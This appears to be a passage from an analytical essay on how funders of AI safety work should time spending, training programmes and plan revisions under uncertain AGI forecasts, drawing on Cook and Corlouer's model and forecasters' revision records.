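These are relative gains, so a 39% gain would raise a 20% chance of success to about 28%. They come mostly from spending faster. At medium difficulty, the best plan spends about 30% of the money each year until 2030 if the median is 2030, and about 12% if the median is 2040. The gains are smallest when the problem is hard and AGI is far away, probably because the funder stays near the flat bottom of the S-shaped curve on any schedule.

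In a separate test in Cook and Corlouer, starting with 10% more money improves the funder's result by 5%, and starting with 50% more improves it by 22%. Timing that improves the result by 15% therefore helps roughly as much as starting with a third more money.

The best plan's advantage over a more sensible rule is smaller. A funder who spends exactly what the investments earn, keeping the total constant, usually gets within 5–15% of the best plan. In a later addition, Cook let nearly all the inputs vary at random and looked for simple rules that worked well on average. The best constant spending rate was 4–6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best rule was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards, though he ran few simulations.

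All the headline gains come from comparisons with benchmarks that ignore when AGI arrives, so we can't tell from them how much a funder loses by planning to the median. Spending 4% a year for ever is slow even for a funder who expects AGI in 2050, while one who was certain of 2030 would spend everything by then.

### Betting on early or late arrival

Using the same model, Cook and Corlouer found that a funder is only occasionally right to bet against the most likely dates by saving money for futures in which AGI comes late. Some people argue for this on the grounds that nothing will help if AGI comes soon. For the bet to make sense, the chance of success has to be very low now but rise steeply once the funder reaches a level of preparedness achievable within a few decades. The risk of other catastrophes must also be low, and influence must either stay fairly cheap or not matter much. In their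 example, the median AGI date is 2030, but AGI arriving immediately would have only a 0.1% chance of going well.

The opposite bet makes sense when influence is essential and will soon be harder to get. In their example, the median is 2050, but the funder still does best to spend heavily at the start because research can't easily replace influence, which will cost far more later. If governments and large companies are about to start competing for AI developers' attention, a funder may have to act now even if AGI is decades away.

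A second version of the model deals with people and organisations instead of money. They can build up their skills and connections or use them in an all-out effort whose results soon go out of date. In every case Cook and Corlouer tried, the all-out effort peaked after the single most likely arrival date. The community's capacity was growing by 20–40% a year in these cases, so waiting increased the size of the effort faster than it reduced the chance of being in time.

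### Forty guesses

The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook says he spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". Some of the guesses were soon out of date. The starting sum of $4 billion was a share of the community's estimated wealth, and more than half of that wealth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the month after publication. The write-up is also inconsistent in places. For example, the gain for medium difficulty and a 2040 median is around 30% in the text, twice the figure in the table.

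Cook and Corlouer thought the biggest weakness was how they treated research the funder doesn't pay for, such as work in universities. If other people do a lot of this research, the funder's schedule may hardly matter.

The model also leaves out most of the help AI could give safety research. In 2022 its creators expected this to make little difference, and suggested anyone who disagreed could add a short period of very productive research just before AGI. That expectation looks much less likely to be right now that AI speeds up progress at a leading company by an estimated factor of 1.7. If safety research speeds up too, money spent in the last year or two before AGI could achieve far more than the model allows, which would favour saving money until then. If it doesn't, the faster arrival of AGI favours spending sooner.

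### The missing comparison

The three reduced equations are simple enough to test a median-based plan directly. In this test, the funder starts in 2022 with $4 billion that grows by 10% a year, and η is 0.3, as in Cook and Corlouer's runs of the reduced model. The test uses their early forecast of a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2030.

If the date is known, the best plan raises spending by r/(1 − η), or about 14% a year, and runs out of money on that date. A funder who treats 2030 as certain therefore spends about $420 million a year at the start and $1.3 billion a year at the end. This plan produces 58 units of research.

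The table gives the average chance of success for two invented problems, both with l = 0.1. The easier one needs 22 units of research for even odds and starts with a 10% chance of success. The harder one needs 60 units and starts with almost no chance.

| Plan | Easier problem | Harder problem |
|---|---|---|
| Median-based, never revised | 84% | 29% |
| Spend only what the money earns | 82% | 41% |
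| Median-based, continually revised | 84% | 44% |
| Best plan over the whole distribution | about 87% | about 46% |

Planning to the median lowers the chance of success by only about three percentage points on the easier problem, but by about 17 on the harder one, where even the crude rule of spending only the earnings does much better. The median-based plan stops at 58 units, which gives slightly less than an even chance of success, and it can't add more in the half of futures where AGI comes after 2030.

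Revision recovers about 15 of the 17 points. In the third row, the funder keeps the same forecast but recalculates the median as time passes without AGI. By 2027 the median has moved to 2032, and by 2030 to late 2034. The funder therefore spends more slowly than the original plan required and still has money after 2030.

But revising the plan recovers none of the loss on the easier problem, where the original plan's mistake was to start too slowly. The best plan initially spends more than twice as much a year, because a little research achieves a lot if AGI arrives in 2025 or 2026. A funder who waits for news can't correct this mistake, because they won't know that AGI is early until it has arrived.

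The example makes several assumptions that favor revision. The funder can change its spending at no cost, research never goes out of date, and a billion dollars buys useful work as soon as the funder decides to spend it. The forecast is also right from the start, so it changes only because AGI hasn't arrived yet, while real forecasters change their minds for many other reasons.

### The value of a better forecast

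Two months after the original model, Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, used it to estimate what a funder gains by correcting a wrong forecast. He took one forecast with a median of 2027 and another with a median of 2039, and let the funder divide its confidence between them. The gain from changing one's mind is

U(best plan for the new view) / U(best plan for the old view) − 1,

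with both plans judged by the new view.

According to Cook's summary, a funder who was almost certain of the later forecast and switches to the earlier one gains 40%, while one who switches the other way gains 20%. The size of these gains is better supported than the claim about which switch gains more. In discussing the detailed results, however, Cook says the largest gains go to people who were wrongly confident of early arrival. The gains in the worked cases are 20% and 35% in the model of money, and 18% and 45% in the model of people and organisations.

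Revising the plan improved it by almost nothing when the funder's confidence in the early forecast changed by less than ten percentage points, and by very little even when it moved from 40% to 60%. Equal confidence in the two forecasts gives a median of 2030, with a 25% chance of arrival by 2026 and a 25% chance after 2041. Moving from 40% to 60% confidence in the early forecast shifts that median by roughly two years. On these figures, a funder who already plans over a wide distribution can ignore many of the changes that forecasters announce.

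Cook doesn't test a median-based plan, since each of his plans uses a whole distribution. The closest he comes is a plan based on near-certainty in one forecast, and the comparison suggests that false confidence does much more harm than being wrong by a year or two. The gains were largest on hard problems, and on easy ones the funder did well whatever the schedule.

### How forecasts have changed since 2018

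Whether revision helps in practice depends on how good the revisions are. Kokotajlo and Lifland have an unusually complete public record of their forecast revisions. The table combines the history the AI Futures Project published in January 2026 with the changes in its April update. AGI here means AI that matches top human experts, although the two forecasters used looser definitions in the early years.

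| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | no record |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | no record |
| November 2020 | 2030 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
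| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's median moved about 20 years earlier within 2020 and has stayed between 2027 and 2030 since. (The figures for 2018 and early 2020 are rough reconstructions from the chance he gave to arrival by 2040.) Lifland's median moved 29 years earlier between 2021 and April 2025, which cut the time left for a plan to produce results from almost four decades to about six years. Someone who put off training researchers in 2021 because there seemed to be plenty of time could not have recovered the lost time by revising the plan in 2025.

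Since then the medians have moved back and forth. Lifland's moved later during 2025, largely because the team corrected its model and got early results from a new one, and both forecasters moved their medians earlier again in April 2026. Someone who acted on each change would have decided to start a PhD in late 2025 and to leave it the following spring.

Some of these changes reflected events and others reflected changes in method. Lifland moved his forecast earlier after AI models did better than he expected on tests, but he thinks his change in mid-2024 came partly from spending time with people who expected AGI soon. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the team's previous model had, largely because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Eleven months later, METR's report on Anthropic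 convinced the team that AI was already speeding up research far more than the model had predicted.

That report caused the largest recent change. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, who was the most confident of early arrival, had given a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. By November all the team's forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027, and Zvi quotes Lifland as saying that his own median had been about 2030. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated the new evidence in several ways and still got dates ranging from February 2027 to the middle of 2028.

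Other forecasters were slower to revise. When Todd scored recent predictions in October, he included his own from August 2025 that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI had solved 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054, but AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026.

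Todd explains that progress had sped up in 2024, but in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he guessed something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He corrected this by the end of 2025 and his forecasts improved, but a plan tied to them would have been too slow for most of a year. He and most others were right that AI would not yet have had large effects on the economy and employment, so a plan to help displaced workers would have needed less correction than one to test new models.

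### Whether waiting brings certainty

A year of news should narrow a forecast on average, but it can also widen it. The AI Futures Project told a reader that the uncertainty could easily grow, especially if progress turned out slower than expected. Computing power and the number of researchers grow more slowly at later dates, which spreads the remaining probability over more years. A planner who delays a slow project until the forecast is clearer could therefore lose a year and end up with a less certain date and a stronger case for the project.

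Ord goes further in his essay for Forethought, arguing that the uncertainty is very unlikely to disappear until the events are upon us, when there will be time only for knee-jerk responses. On this view, people who wait for certainty are in effect choosing the bluntest options. Ord's own median was still 2038 when Wiblin interviewed him, but he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months.

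The reaction to METR's report partly supports him. The report is some of the strongest published evidence on the pace of AI research, yet Zvi and Naam still expect slower progress than Lifland's team does.

A funder can choose between two projects while still uncertain, as long as the evidence shows which side of a threshold the probabilities fall on. For people who trust METR, the report showed that. Whether such evidence comes soon enough to act on is a harder question. Lifland now worries that humanity could lose control of its future within three to 12 months, which is enough time to move money and experienced researchers but far too little to train new ones.

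### A warning before AGI arrives

Cook and Corlouer also tested a case in which the funder learns AGI's exact arrival date shortly before it arrives. With six months' warning and the ability to spend 10% of its money in that time, the funder's result was 36% better than with no warning. With a year's warning and the ability to spend 20%, it was 56% better.

These figures don't show that a funder can wait and rely on a warning to fix a bad plan. In both cases the funder had already planned as well as possible, and the figures compare getting a warning with getting none. Under the best plan, the funder also spent more in the years before the warning.

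One reason may be the assumption that last-minute spending achieves very little. During the warning, doubling the research budget speeds up research by only 3.5%. Cook and Corlouer assumed this because the most useful work might by then be possible only inside a few secure laboratories, and because people may care less about money if they think AGI is near. Almost all the benefit comes from acting on the extra knowledge rather than from having saved a large sum to spend during the warning.

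As one reviewer noticed, the two percentages also depend on whether spending is counted in millions or billions of dollars, which shouldn't matter. The model raises spending to a power of 0.3 before the warning and 0.05 during it. At $800 million a year, the result for the warning period is about a fifth of the earlier one if spending is counted in millions, but slightly larger if it is counted in billions. The unit therefore changes how productive the warning period seems. The main results avoid this problem because they assume that no warning comes.

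### Choices that can't wait

Revision did so well on the harder of the two invented problems because money is the easiest thing to redirect. Much of what safety organisations need is less flexible. Ord lists founding a research field, building a movement, completing a PhD and rising through a government department among the kinds of work that take years to pay off. People can abandon any of these in a week, but if they learn in 2032 that they should have started in 2026, they can't recover the missed years.

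| Choice made now | If AI comes sooner than expected | If AI takes longer than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Save most of the money | Too late to pay for slow research | Still available |
| Spend most of the money | More research is finished | Little left for later |
| Delay a training programme | Little lost | Some years of graduates lost for good |
| Start a training programme | Stop it and move the staff | Graduates arrive on time |
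| Tell the public to expect AI in a named year | The warning was useful | Trust may be hard to regain |

The table suggests a reason to begin some slow projects before knowing whether there will be time for them. Suppose a training programme is worth running only if AI takes more than ten years. Its funders think this is 40% likely, and within a year they will know whether it is true. Starting now costs £1 million, which they lose if they cancel. If they go ahead, the year's head start is worth £2 million. On average, starting now gains 0.4 × £2 million = £800,000 and loses 0.6 × £1 million = £600,000, so they should start now even though they will probably cancel.

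The loss from cancelling could be more than £1 million, because students may have moved countries or turned down other jobs, and an organisation that closes programmes after every forecast will find it hard to recruit. If the loss were £1.5 million, the funders would do better to wait.

It is usually easier to revise a plan that expected AI too early than one that expected it too late. A planner who prepared for 2028 and then learns that AI will take longer can usually pace the work differently, provided some money and staff are left. But if the plan was for 2038 and the planner learns in 2027 that AI is a year away, they can speed up only the work that doesn't need years. The best first version of a revisable plan therefore keeps enough money for a long wait, but immediately does the work that would be most useful in the next year or two. It also starts the slowest projects that might still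 be useful.

### Dates and capability triggers

Planners who intend to revise can review the plan on fixed dates or when AI reaches a chosen level of capability. A capability trigger seems better because a team checking whether AI has become dangerous cares about its abilities, not the year. The review would also come sooner if progress sped up and later if it slowed down.

Anthropic has a trigger of this kind. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that it is the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development and to have made its AI much harder to steal. In August 2026, it reported that its models had not reached this point.

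METR then investigated for 11 weeks and estimated that progress had doubled. The range around that estimate was so wide that the true figure could have been well below the line or far above it. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the line. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human help.

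So a company can set a clear trigger and still learn only afterwards that it may have reached that trigger. The problem gets worse as progress speeds up. In April 2026 Kokotajlo estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long they would take a person, was doubling every four months. At that rate, the length grows by more than half during an 11-week investigation.

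A trigger therefore has to go off long before the event the team is preparing for. If a measure doubles every d months and a team needs L months to prepare, the team should act when the measure reaches 2^(−L/d) of the critical level. In April, Kokotajlo thought full automation of coding might require AI to complete tasks that take a person a year. A team that needed 18 months' notice would then have to act when AI could complete tasks that take a person about two working weeks. If the doubling time were six months, the team could wait until those tasks took about six weeks.

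The critical level is a guess. Kokotajlo had put it at three years until the April update, when he lowered it to one year after being impressed by a new model from Anthropic. With a doubling time of four months, that change alone brought the expected date forward by about six months. The choice of measure matters too. If Naam is right that AI does much worse on real work than on benchmarks, a trigger based on benchmarks will go off early, before one based on real work. For preparations that can't be rushed, a trigger that goes off too early is usually less harmful than one that goes off too late.

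Calendar dates are cruder, but everyone can agree on when one has arrived. They suit work that already follows a calendar, such as degrees, grants and elections, and they force a review even if every measure turns out to be misleading. However, important events can happen between reviews. A funder that reviewed its plans every January would have had to wait two months after METR's report to respond.

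An organisation can combine scheduled reviews with a capability threshold, and act on whichever comes first. For example, the funders of a training programme might review it every two years, or as soon as AI can reliably complete two-week tasks in their own field. They should also decide before the programme starts how they would respond to each outcome, because 11 weeks of investigation followed by months of debate could use up most of the notice they had.
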